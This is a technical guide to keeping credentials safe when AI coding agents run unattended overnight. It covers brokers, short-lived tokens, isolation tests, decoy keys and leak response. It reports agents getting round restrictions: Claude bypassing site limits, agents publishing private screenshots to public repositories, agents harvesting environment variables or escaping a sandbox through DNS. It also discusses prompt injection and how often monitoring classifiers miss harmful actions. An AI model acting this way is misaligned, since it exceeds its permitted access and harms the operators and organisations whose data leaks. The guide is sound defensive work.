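A broker protects keys by collecting them in one place, so a flaw in the broker can expose all of them. By mid-November, before the kit flaw became public, stack.watch had listed 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, with an average score of 6.6 out of ten. Only two directly concerned credentials. One was the extra header described above, and the other was a flaw in which changing the capitalization of a host name could let real login tokens into the sandbox. This count does not mean Docker's product is worse than its competitors, since a product with no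 published flaws may have had less scrutiny.

Anthropic has found that the virtual machine software, gVisor and the kernel filters in its products have been dependable, and that its own code is the weak point. In the Cowork case, the part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had written itself. The dependable components have been through years of attacks and repairs. A broker that an operator writes for one job will not have been, so it should do as little as possible.

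Hosted services carry a similar risk. Daytona (2026), which sells sandboxes for agents, told some customers in April to replace their API keys after a researcher reported a flaw in its default set-up. It also asked them to search their logs for unexplained actions. An operator who keeps a list of the keys each job used can respond to such a notice much faster.

For the example job, the broker needs only three keys. Docker's `sbx secret import --all` can copy more than these, because it imports every key it recognises from the operator's environment variables. The operator should instead store each key separately and tie it to one sandbox with `--sandbox`. The operator should also check which domains each key is sent to. Docker's built-in setting for Anthropic sends the key to four domains, including the `claude.ai` website, but the job needs only the API.

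The broker and the sandbox software also need regular updates, because network filters can have gaps that let data past the allowlist. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records one such gap, which Docker fixed in version 0.33.0.

### Short-lived tokens and identity federation

A broker makes a key harder to steal, and an expiry date makes the key less useful if someone steals it anyway. Kenney and colleagues scored the risk of a stolen long-lived token being reused at 20 without a vault and 8 with one. Some of the risk remains because a vault doesn't make the token expire.

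One-hour tokens are practical for overnight runs only if the host keeps renewing them, as it does for a GitHub App. In the broker that Loganathan describes, the operator supplies a small web service that issues tokens. When the sandbox contacts an approved host and the broker has no current token, the broker gets one from this service, adds it to the agent's request, and keeps it for a set time. If the service fails or returns a malformed answer, the broker rejects the request.

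When Docker's proxy fetches a token by running a command on the host, it keeps the token for 55 minutes by default. A new one-hour token is therefore replaced five minutes before it expires. But if the command returns a one-hour token that is already 20 minutes old, the token expires 15 minutes before Docker replaces it, and the agent's requests fail until then. The `--refresh` option sets a shorter period.

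For cloud accounts, identity federation can replace stored keys. The cloud provider agrees to trust identities that another system vouches for, such as a build service or a company's login system. An administrator creates a role, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily, and writes a rule for who may use it. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The host gets a signed identity token from the trusted system. The token names the system that issued it, the job it belongs to and the service it is meant for.
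2. The host sends the identity token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with the administrator's rule.
4. If they match, the provider returns temporary credentials for the role.

The host then has no permanent cloud key for anyone to steal. On Amazon's cloud, the temporary credentials last one hour by default, and the host can request as little as 15 minutes. It can also restrict a single session further, for example to just one of the storage folders that the role can open.

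With federation, much of the risk lies in the administrator's rule for which jobs can take on a role. If the rule accepts any project in the company, an unrelated project can take on the role. The rule should name the exact job, and the role should permit only what that job needs. The identity token must also stay out of the sandbox, because any program that holds it can exchange it for credentials until it expires.

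To revoke Amazon's temporary credentials, an administrator changes the role so that it refuses every session that began before a certain time. Amazon does not let the administrator cancel just one set. The change also interrupts other jobs that use the role, which is a good reason to give the overnight job its own role.

On a laptop, developers can often get temporary credentials by signing in through the company's login system. That sign-in may expire overnight, so the operator should check that it lasts longer than the job.

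### An eight-hour run with one-hour tokens

Suppose the agent runs from 22:00 to 06:00 with GitHub tokens that last one hour. The host requests a new token every 55 minutes, nine in all. The last one, requested at 05:20, expires at 06:20 unless the host revokes it when the job ends.

A copy of the current token leaks at 01:30. The host requested this token at 00:45, so it expires at 01:45. The table compares the token with a 90-day key that the operator created when the run began.

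| | One-hour token | 90-day key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of its life | 00:45 | 22:00 |
| Time left when it leaks at 01:30 | 15 minutes | 89 days, 20 hours and 30 minutes |
| Usable time if the operator revokes it at 07:00 | 15 minutes | 5 hours and 30 minutes |
| Usable time if nobody notices | 15 minutes | 89 days, 20 hours and 30 minutes |

A thief could use the token for up to an hour if it leaked as soon as the host received it. For leaks at random times during the run, the thief would have about 32 minutes on average. With the long-lived key, the average would be almost 90 days, roughly 4,000 times as long, if nobody revoked it. If the operator found the leak the next morning, the gap would be much smaller, but the thief would still have had the key for most of the night.

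Many attackers can find and use a leaked key within half an hour. In an experiment at Stony Brook University, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis hid decoy keys in 300 container images and published the images without advertising them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round, bots took a median of 51 seconds to use an Amazon key. They used all the Amazon keys within 15 minutes. Most began with a harmless request to check whether the key worked, and about half of the network addresses stopped there. Bots constantly watch the public place where these keys were published, so attackers may take much longer to find a key that leaks into a private log.

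Expiry is more effective against attackers who wait. In the same experiment, bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after each release and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last release, when a one-hour token would have long expired, someone emptied one account in less than a day. The researchers suspect that thieves resell working keys and the buyers use them later.

Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* reports that one attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from at least 19,000 machines between 9 and 19 November. Even after the machines were repaired, the stolen credentials kept working until they expired or their owners revoked them.

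Renewal does not limit misuse by the agent itself. If the agent starts following an injected instruction at 01:30, it doesn't need to copy the token, because the host supplies a new one at 01:40 and four more before morning. The agent can keep misusing its access until 06:00, just as it could with the 90-day key.

The operator can shorten that period by supplying a credential only when the job needs it. In the example job, the registry token could be available for the first hour, while the agent tries new package versions, and the GitHub write token for ten minutes at the end, after the tests have passed. An agent following an injected instruction could then push code only during those ten minutes, although it might have prepared the harmful change earlier.

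The host should also stop renewing tokens at a fixed time, even if the agent is still working. Otherwise, a stuck agent could keep its access for days. Changing the stored key may not cut off a running agent. In Docker's sandbox, changing a key shared by all sandboxes doesn't affect sandboxes that are already running, but changing a key specific to one sandbox takes effect immediately.

### Limiting the damage when no key leaks

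An agent can do serious damage with a credential that never leaks. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, deleted the environment for Amazon's Cost Explorer service. Hiding the credential would not have prevented the deletion if the agent had permission to delete. Docker sells a product meant to prevent such incidents, so it has an interest in the story.

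**Spending caps** can be as simple as a prepaid balance with automatic top-ups turned off. The Stony Brook experiment lost only about $60 in model credits because its accounts held no more. If a normal run costs $20, a balance or cap of $40 leaves room for an unusually expensive run without risking a large bill.

Cloud spending is harder to cap because billing figures can be hours behind and many budget tools only send a warning. A quota on the number or size of machines takes effect sooner because it blocks the request that would create the cost.

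Narrow permissions also make a stolen model key less appealing. In the second round of the Stony Brook experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used any of those to run a model. The bots could apparently tell restricted keys from unrestricted ones. The key for the example job needs permission to run the model, but not to manage files, users or other keys.

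**Rate limits** control how quickly an agent can spend money or repeat an action. With only the $40 cap, an agent stuck in a loop could spend it all before midnight and do no more work. Adding a limit of $5 an hour spreads the $40 over eight hours, so an agent that recovers from the loop can continue. The broker can also count actions. The example job should open one pull request, so the broker can refuse a second, which prevents the agent from flooding the project even if it misreads its instructions.

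**Read-only database roles** suit jobs that need live data and cannot rely on a local database or on queries run beforehand. In PostgreSQL, such a role might look like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_read LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO agent_read;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.order_counts TO agent_read;
```

Here `order_counts` is a view, a saved query that returns daily totals without customers' names. The agent can read the view but not the tables behind it. The operator should rely on these permissions rather than on PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting, which a program can switch off for itself. The role should not own any tables or belong to a more powerful role.

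Anthropic argues that companies can use an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. Read access still lets the agent copy data, and a badly written query can slow the database for customers. Connecting the agent to a replica, a copy kept in sync with the main database, avoids most of the slowdown.

**Separate test accounts** protect production even when the operator gets a permission wrong. If an agent's cloud credential lets it delete everything in an account that contains only test machines, the agent can destroy only machines the team can rebuild. A test environment inside the production account is less safe, because one overly broad permission can cover both test and production machines.

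A test account may still contain a role that gives access to production, or may send email to real customers listed in an old copy of the database. The operator should look for such links and remove them before the first overnight run. The account also needs its own spending cap, since test machines cost as much to run as any others.

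## Handling a missing credential when nobody is there

An agent with a scoped credential set will sometimes need a login the operator did not foresee. In the example job, a new version of the payment library might call a service that requires a password. The operator would deal with this in a minute during the day, but at three in the morning the agent has to stop, continue without the login, or wait. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. A missing credential is an example of this, and in an overnight job nobody is there to do the configuring.

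### Stopping, continuing or waiting

The best response depends mostly on how much of the remaining work needs the missing service.

| Response | Suitable when | Example | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Everything left depends on the service | The only task is to upgrade a private library, and the registry refuses the login | The operator loses the rest of the night |
| Continue without it | The other tasks are independent | The agent cannot run the payment tests but has other failing tests to fix | Part of the result is untested |
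| Wait | The fault will probably clear by itself, or somebody is on call | A token has expired and the host is about to renew it | The sandbox keeps its access while the agent does nothing |

Continuing without the credential is usually the best default for coding work, because a person will review the changes. But the agent may report success for code it could not test, or replace the missing service with a fake one so that the tests pass. Stopping is better when later steps depend on the one the agent can't complete. For example, if the agent can't download the new version of a library, any code it writes for that version is guesswork.

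The agent should wait only for a limited time. It might retry for ten minutes and then treat the credential as missing. If it waits from 03:00 until the operator returns at 07:00, it loses four hours while the host keeps renewing its tokens. Saving the work and closing the sandbox achieves as much as waiting, with less risk. A company can wake an engineer instead, but somebody who has just woken up and has not followed the job can't easily judge a request for more access.

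### How current systems respond

If a third party's kit needs an approval that the operator has not yet given, and nobody can answer the prompt, Docker Sandboxes starts the sandbox without the credential. It prints a warning if the kit marks the credential as required. Without the model key, the agent will get nothing done, so the script that launches the job should stop if this warning appears.

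When the agent contacts a host outside the allowlist, Ghosh's Tracekit Box holds the connection for up to two minutes so that a person can run `tkbox approve` on the host machine. Nothing in the virtual machine can run that command. Up to 16 such requests can be pending at once. If nobody is there overnight, a script that tries ten unlisted hosts one after another would spend 20 minutes waiting for refusals. With the setting `inspect: all`, Tracekit Box refuses unlisted hosts immediately.

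Claude Code's response depends on its settings. When its built-in sandbox blocks a connection, the command's result names the blocked host, which helps the agent report the missing access. In auto mode, Claude can also rerun the command with a request for access to that host, and the classifier determines whether to allow it for that one command. According to Anthropic, a strict allowlist rules out such requests. The `dontAsk` permission mode denies attempts to retry a command outside the sandbox.

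An auto mode run can also get stuck. After a block, Claude looks for a safer alternative or asks the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). If it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In a terminal left open overnight, the run will then wait until someone answers the approval prompt in the morning.

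*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter rule that Anthropic uses in its own model evaluations. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An operator could similarly send the agent to its next task after an ordinary login failure, but end the run if the agent tries to send a placeholder to an unapproved host. The rule needs some care because a request to the cloud metadata address is not in itself a sign of an attack. Amazon's programming libraries make that request automatically when they find no key.

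### Preparing for the gap

The operator can find most missing credentials in advance by rehearsing the job during the day with the same image, allowlist and credentials it uses at night. The broker records each host the sandbox contacts, the type of request, any credential the broker added, and whether it refused the request. Tracekit Box's signed log already records this, although it counts refusals beyond 20 a second instead of logging each one.

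One rehearsal is rarely enough, because a program that fails at its first login never reaches the second login. For each refusal, the operator has to grant the access or decide that the job can do without it, then repeat the run until no new host appears.

The rehearsal should also last longer than the shortest-lived credential. Docker can fetch a key from a password manager such as 1Password, but the manager's command-line tool has to be logged in on the host. Docker checks the login when the operator registers the key, then reuses a fetched key for 55 minutes. A half-hour rehearsal would therefore succeed even if the password manager locks itself after an hour.

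The agent may take a different route through the same task at night, so it also needs written instructions for anything the rehearsal missed. For the example job, they might read:

```text
Permitted credentials (the broker adds them to your requests):
- Model provider: model requests only
- GitHub: company/shop only; push agent/* branches, open one pull request
- Company package registry: downloads only

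If a step needs any other login:
1. Do not look for another key, account or service.
2. Record the time, command, service and error in gaps.md.
   Leave out keys and personal data. Do not commit the file.
3. Mark every test that depends on the login as "not run".
4. Go on to the next task below. If none is left, stop.
```

The last step helps only if the file lists several tasks. If it lists three or four independent tasks in order of importance, the agent still has something useful to do after a failure.

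The operator can record approvals in advance too. For a third party's kit in Docker, this means running the kit once with somebody present or writing the approval in `~/.config/sbx/credentials.yaml`:

```yaml
bindings:
  github:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.github.com, github.com]
```

This entry allows the use of a GitHub key at two addresses. The operator stores the key itself separately. Docker's built-in agents don't need such an entry.

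This preparation can be tiresome. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Evan Magnussen, platform engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, describes the work before auto mode as a tedious cycle of curating lists of approved commands by hand. But a list of three credentials and a few hosts is much shorter than a list of every command an agent may run, and it changes less often.

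### When the agent looks for another way

Withholding a credential may push the agent towards a worse solution. In NordLayer's case, the assistant found its secrets file missing and retrieved every environment variable instead. Two disclosures from autumn 2026 suggest this is a real problem.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. In two cases, Claude reached data normally available for a fee by using access tokens that public websites give to any visitor. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.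 Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The disclosure covers one company's models and does not measure how often agents behave this way elsewhere.

In one of these cases, the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, and Claude submitted one. In another, the instructions told Claude to stop before the final submission, but it expected another confirmation page and sent the form by mistake. Clearer wording might have prevented the first failure, but probably not the second.

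*PixelLeak*, from the security company Glow, describes a similar pattern in everyday development work. Developers asked coding agents to fix a user interface and show reviewers the result in screenshots. GitHub's image upload worked only in a browser, so agents working from the command line put the images in public repositories. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customers' billing records. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week.

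Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model. The agent reasoned that reviewers had to see the images and that the private repository could contain only one web page. It met both conditions by creating a public repository for the screenshots. Any developer would have known to keep the images private, but the agent did not treat that as a condition.

The scale of the problem is uncertain. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or whether outsiders downloaded any. The mechanism is better supported than the image count because Glow reproduced it.

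A narrower credential would have blocked the most common form of this leak. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository under the employee's own username, which the agent could use because it had the employee's login. The example job's GitHub token cannot create repositories, so GitHub would refuse if the agent tried to create one. The operator should therefore plan as if the agent will ignore the written instructions, and check what it could still reach.

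The instructions are still worth having because they give the agent an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. Better tools also help. According to Mynavi News, GitHub gave `gh` an `--attach` option for images on 1 September, which removes the original reason for the workaround. The option needs write access to the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves.

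### The morning report

The report should combine the agent's account with records from the host, because an agent that found a workaround may describe it as an ordinary step. For the example job, it might contain:

| Item | Source | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of each task | Agent | Library upgraded, 11 of 12 failing tests fixed |
| Missing access | Agent | 03:04, `npm test`, the payment company's test service refused the login |
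| Workarounds | Agent | Used a recorded response from the old library version |
| Tests not run | Test results | 6, compared with none in the rehearsal |
| Refused requests | Broker | 14 to one host between 03:04 and 03:06 |
| Credentials used | Broker | GitHub token: one push and one pull request |
| Suggested fix | Agent | A test-mode key that can only create test payments |
| End of the run | Host | 05:40, no tasks left |

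The operator should start with any differences between the broker's record and `gaps.md`. If the broker refused requests that do not appear in `gaps.md`, the agent or a program it started tried something the agent did not report. Fourteen requests to one host in two minutes are probably automatic retries, while requests to 14 different hosts look more like a search for a way around the missing credential.

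The suggested fix also needs scrutiny, because an injected instruction could make the agent ask for a powerful key and give a plausible reason, and an operator in a hurry might grant it. It is safer to work out the narrowest credential that would suffice from the failed request, then rehearse the task again before the next overnight run.

### Whether human approval is the stronger safeguard

Glow's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, say that most agents can be configured not to work unattended and that security teams should control this setting. Their advice would rule out overnight work. It also depends on a person at the keyboard catching what an unattended run would miss, but evidence from Claude Code suggests that approving commands one at a time is a weak safeguard.

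Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The built-in sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Auto mode's classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's measurements.

Anthropic's newer figure for the approval rate, published in August, is 97%. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also describes an experiment that tested human review directly, and @IT's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* gives the details. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the experiment measured. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, but nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

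| | Blocked the dangerous command | Share of 1,053 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped almost nothing beyond what auto mode stopped alone. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level.

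The experiment may still underestimate a careful developer, because the testers worked in a special environment and had less reason to worry than someone whose own keys and projects were at stake. But the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas misuse of a credential can look like a normal push or upload, which would be harder for people and classifiers to recognise.

Auto mode also did better in real sessions, but those results are harder to interpret. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

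None of the other figures gives the chance that an overnight job will misuse a credential:

- **The 93% and 97% approval rates** don't show how many approvals were mistakes, because most requests are harmless.
- **The 84% reduction** counts prompts, not accidents or leaks.
- **The 17% and 11% miss rates** for auto mode come from different tests, so the lower one doesn't prove that the classifier improved.

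The classifier's miss rate also depends on the situation. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode did not review file edits. An unforeseen login often creates the same ambiguity, because the operator has made the goal clear without saying which accounts the agent may use to reach it.

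In tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, improvements to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. According to Help Net Security, Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is still statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through in the August experiment. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

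When an agent runs unattended, nobody can interrupt it if it goes off course, and that loss matters more than the loss of individual approvals. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Time limits and the rule that ends a run after a suspicious request replace only part of this supervision.

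People also seem to judge larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An operator can keep this kind of review by asking for a plan before leaving and reading the proposed changes before merging them. The plan should list the services the agent expects to use, so the operator can supply a missing credential or drop the task while still at the keyboard.

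## Testing the isolation beforehand and checking the run afterwards

Mistakes that expose a credential rarely interrupt a job, so the operator has to look for them. Before the first overnight run, the agent should try some requests that must work and some that must fail. Each morning, the operator compares the run with what the job should have done and revokes any key that may have leaked.

### Why the test needs two kinds of check

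A positive check confirms that a permitted request, such as fetching the job's code, works. A negative check confirms that a forbidden request, such as reading a file of cloud keys, fails. Both are needed because a sandbox with a broken network connection passes almost every negative check, since nothing can leave it, and an agent that runs with the operator's own logins passes every positive check.

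A test that expects a request to fail can pass even if the sandbox doesn't block the request. On a laptop, for example, a request to the cloud metadata address fails because there is no metadata service. The operator should run the test on the machine that will do the job, and first confirm that the same request gets an answer when sent from outside the sandbox.

### The Corvic experiment

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault in this way on 27 September 2026. Like the brokers described earlier, the vault keeps keys outside the sandbox and adds them to requests. Each service has a connector, a record that holds the service's address, its key and where the key goes in a request. The experiment used two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, a database of economic statistics, and 16 probes in seven areas. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

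The main positive check was a request to GitHub for the identity of the logged-in user. It succeeded even though the code in the sandbox had supplied no key. The negative checks looked for keys in several places:

- None of the 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or value, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, showed no login and no token.
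- OpenAI's API reported a missing login, even while the GitHub connector was attached.
- Requests to the metadata addresses of Amazon's and Google's clouds timed out after six seconds.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector didn't work. It put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED rejected the request, though no key leaked. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure didn't count for or against the vault's security. An operator who ran only negative checks would have approved the FRED connector and discovered only during the overnight run that the agent couldn't use it.

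The threat scores mentioned earlier come from the same paper. This is the full set, out of a maximum of 25:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Hidden instructions steer the agent | 25 | 12 |
| A key goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| The agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has more authority than it needs | 20 | 15 |
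| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages contain a key | 16 | 8 |
| A connector has the wrong settings | 9 | 6 |

The scores are judgements rather than results of the 16 probes. The probes did not test an injected instruction or an over-privileged connector, the two threats with the highest remaining scores (15 and 12). Kenney and colleagues suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault, which would replace one of the judgements with a measurement.

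The researchers tested their own company's product in their own account. They ran a small, hand-picked set of probes and did not repeat them to see whether results varied. They did not test redirects, web addresses that change between the check and the connection, tokens that a service issues during a login, MCP sessions, browser tools, or an approved service that an attacker has taken over. They also did not test whether the vault refuses a forbidden action. An operator can borrow the experiment's design but needs to add that check.

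### A test for the example job

The agent should run the test, because a command the operator types may not go through the sandbox. Anthropic says that commands typed at the `!` prompt in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude asks to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the operator should decline.

The following script covers most of the negative checks. It prints names but never values, because its output goes to the model provider. `/home/operator` stands for the operator's real home folder.

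```bash
bash -c 'compgen -e'
for h in "$HOME" /home/operator; do
  for p in .aws .azure .ssh .kube .config/gcloud .config/gh \
           .docker/config.json .git-credentials .netrc .npmrc .pypirc; do
    [ -e "$h/$p" ] && echo "FOUND $h/$p"
  done
done
for s in "$SSH_AUTH_SOCK" /var/run/docker.sock; do
  [ -S "$s" ] && echo "FOUND $s"
done
for a in 169.254.169.254 169.254.170.2; do
  curl --noproxy '*' -s -o /dev/null -m 6 "http://$a/" && echo "REACHED $a"
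done
getent hosts example.com > /dev/null && echo "REACHED DNS"
echo "finished"
```

The first line lists the environment variables, which the operator compares with the ones the job needs. After that, the script should print only `finished`. A sandbox that blocks access to files instead of leaving them out may still show that a path exists, so a `FOUND` line should be investigated but doesn't always mean a leak. If `curl` or `getent` is missing, the shell prints "command not found" and the script skips that check but still prints `finished`. The operator can confirm that the script is able to find things by creating an empty `.aws` folder in the sandbox and running the script again.

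The script tries two metadata addresses because credential thieves also try more than one. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes malware from August that collected credentials from the metadata services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It used a separate address, `169.254.170.2`, for Amazon's containers. The `getent` line tests whether the sandbox can look up internet names. A program can hide data in such lookups, and Ghosh cites a September report that one of OpenAI's research agents used them to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox.

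The remaining checks go through the broker:

| What the agent tries | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| `git ls-remote origin` | A list of branches |
| Pushing an empty commit to `agent/test` | GitHub accepts it |
| `npm view @company/ui version` | A version number |
| Pushing the same commit to `main` | GitHub refuses it |
| `git ls-remote` on another private repository | The broker refuses it |
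| A `PUT` request to the package registry | The broker refuses it |
| `curl http://169.254.169.254/` through the broker | The broker refuses it |
| A request to a test server that the operator controls | The server receives no real key |
| Opening a harmless marker file in the operator's `~/.ssh` with the agent's file tool | The tool cannot read it |

The push to `main` has to be a real one. `git push --dry-run` never sends the change, so GitHub can't reject it and the command appears to succeed. Pushing an empty commit does little harm if the rule is missing. If a push to `main` starts a deployment, it is safer to test on a spare repository with the same rules.

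The operator briefly adds the test server's address to the allowlist. Otherwise, the broker refuses the connection and the test doesn't show whether the broker would have sent a key there. The test should use a dummy key so that a failed check doesn't expose the real one.

The broker's refusals don't show how much authority a token has, and a thief would use the token without going through the broker. The operator should therefore also test the GitHub token directly from the host by trying to open a private repository that the token should not have access to.

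The script is quick enough to run at the start of every job. In Ghosh's tests, refusing the metadata address took 0.08 seconds and swapping a placeholder for a key took 0.10 seconds. The launch script can stop the job if an unexpected line appears. This matters because updates to the sandbox or the broker can change the defaults.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary token, is a key with no legitimate use that raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how one exposed an intrusion. In April 2025, an attacker exploited a flawed workflow to take secrets from the company's GitHub repositories, then ran the scanner TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. One was a decoy Amazon key, and testing it sent an alarm to the company's Slack. The security team contained the intrusion within minutes.

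Decoys work well against thieves who immediately test everything they steal. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that six cloud machines stole 53 decoy Amazon keys over six days and tried each one on a paid AI service within ten seconds. Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran 951 simulated attacks by AI agents on an Amazon test network. Of the agents that gained administrator access, 95.9% had triggered a decoy before their first critical action.

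A choosier thief is harder to catch. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for a thief who picks one visible credential at random:

$$\text{chance of an alarm} = \frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta)$$

Here *m* is the number of real credentials, *k* the number of decoys, and *β* the share of uses that the alarm misses. Suppose the job's three keys are readable and the alarm misses 10% of uses. One decoy gives a 22.5% chance of an alarm, and six give 60%. If the thief can tell which keys are real, for example because a settings file names them, the chance falls to almost zero.

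Some thieves can recognise decoys. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) explains that an Amazon key's identifier contains an account number, and that free decoys from canarytokens.org came from a handful of accounts. TruffleHog can therefore spot them without contacting Amazon. Grafana Labs uses a paid version of the decoys that avoids this detection. *PHANTOM* (2026) estimates that scanners would flag 39.1% of decoys made from a template, compared with 13% of decoys tailored to an organisation's naming habits.

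For an overnight job, a reasonable start is to put one decoy credential in the sandbox after the acceptance test and a different one in the operator's own `~/.aws/credentials`. If the second one sets off its alarm, something has read the operator's home folder, and every credential in it is suspect. The operator should trigger each decoy once to confirm that the alarm arrives.

If a decoy key has raised no alarm, that shows only that no use of it has reached the alarm service. A thief may have copied the key but not tried it yet, recognised it as a decoy, or taken a different key. The alarm service may also have been down. In the example job, the allowlist blocks Amazon, so an agent that tries the decoy from inside the sandbox produces a refusal in the broker's log but no alarm. A decoy also doesn't detect an agent misusing its own permitted credentials.

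### The morning check

The morning report described earlier covers how the work went. The operator should do the security check before opening the agent's folder in an editor or starting a new agent there.

The operator compares the broker's log with a list of expected requests from the rehearsal. In the example job, the list covers model requests, package downloads, fetches from one repository, one push and one pull request. The record of Ghosh's demonstration run shows 39 connections, one hold for approval, two refusals and one use of a secret. The operator has to know how the software counts these events. The held connection also appears as a refusal because nobody approved it, and the refused request to the metadata address isn't among the 39.

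Even when its signatures are valid, the log doesn't list the programs that ran inside the virtual machine or show whether the data sent to an approved host was harmless. In Ghosh's set-up, another program running under the operator's account could also have forged entries before they were signed.

After a run, the operator first reads the changed files that can run code, as when reviewing a patch. A worm that spread through npm in August added commands to `.claude/settings.json` and `.vscode/tasks.json`. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that these commands ran as soon as a person or a coding agent opened the project folder.

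**Transcripts and saved settings.** Cybernews reports Apiiro's advice to treat `.claude/`, `.cursor/`, `.gemini/` and `.specstory/`, along with agents' memory files, as places that hold secrets. Apiiro's results showed that scanners miss many passwords in them. The host has the exact values of the job's three keys, so it can also search for those, whatever their format. This search should run on the host because a list of keys must not enter the sandbox.

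A secret scanner can set off the operator's own decoy keys. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that TruffleHog tests whether the keys it finds work, which looks like an attack. TruffleHog's `--no-verification` option prevents this.

Even if spending is below the cap, the operator should compare the provider's count of model requests with the broker's. If the provider billed for requests that the broker never forwarded, somebody else has the key. The operator should also check cloud accounts, including AI services that the team doesn't use, because the thieves who took hrbrmstr's decoys tried AI services first.

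**New accounts and tokens.** Someone who steals a key may use it to create another in case the first is revoked. GitHub's guide to security incidents lists the places to check: deploy keys, webhooks (which send data to an outside address when chosen events occur), build machines, installed apps and workflow files. An organisation's audit log also records new tokens, changed permissions and repositories made public.

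### Responding to a suspected leak

GitHub advises treating a warning as real if nobody can quickly rule it out. The usual order is:

1. Revoke the credential at the service that issued it.
2. End the sessions that are still using it.
3. Inspect what anyone did with it.
4. Replace it with a new one.
5. Remove the remaining copies.

**Revoking.** Anyone who knows the value of a GitHub personal token can revoke it through a public interface. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, users can also revoke all their credentials at once from their account settings, which is useful when an operator doesn't know which one leaked.

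After deleting a key, the operator should check that it has stopped working. Leon, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that some of Google's servers went on accepting deleted API keys. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that the keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials. One refused request doesn't prove that a key has stopped working, because the next request may reach a server that still accepts it.

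A provider's automatic response to a leak may not revoke the key. Truffle Security checked 64,024 leaked Amazon keys and found 88% still active, according to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials*. Amazon had already flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, but all 929 still worked.

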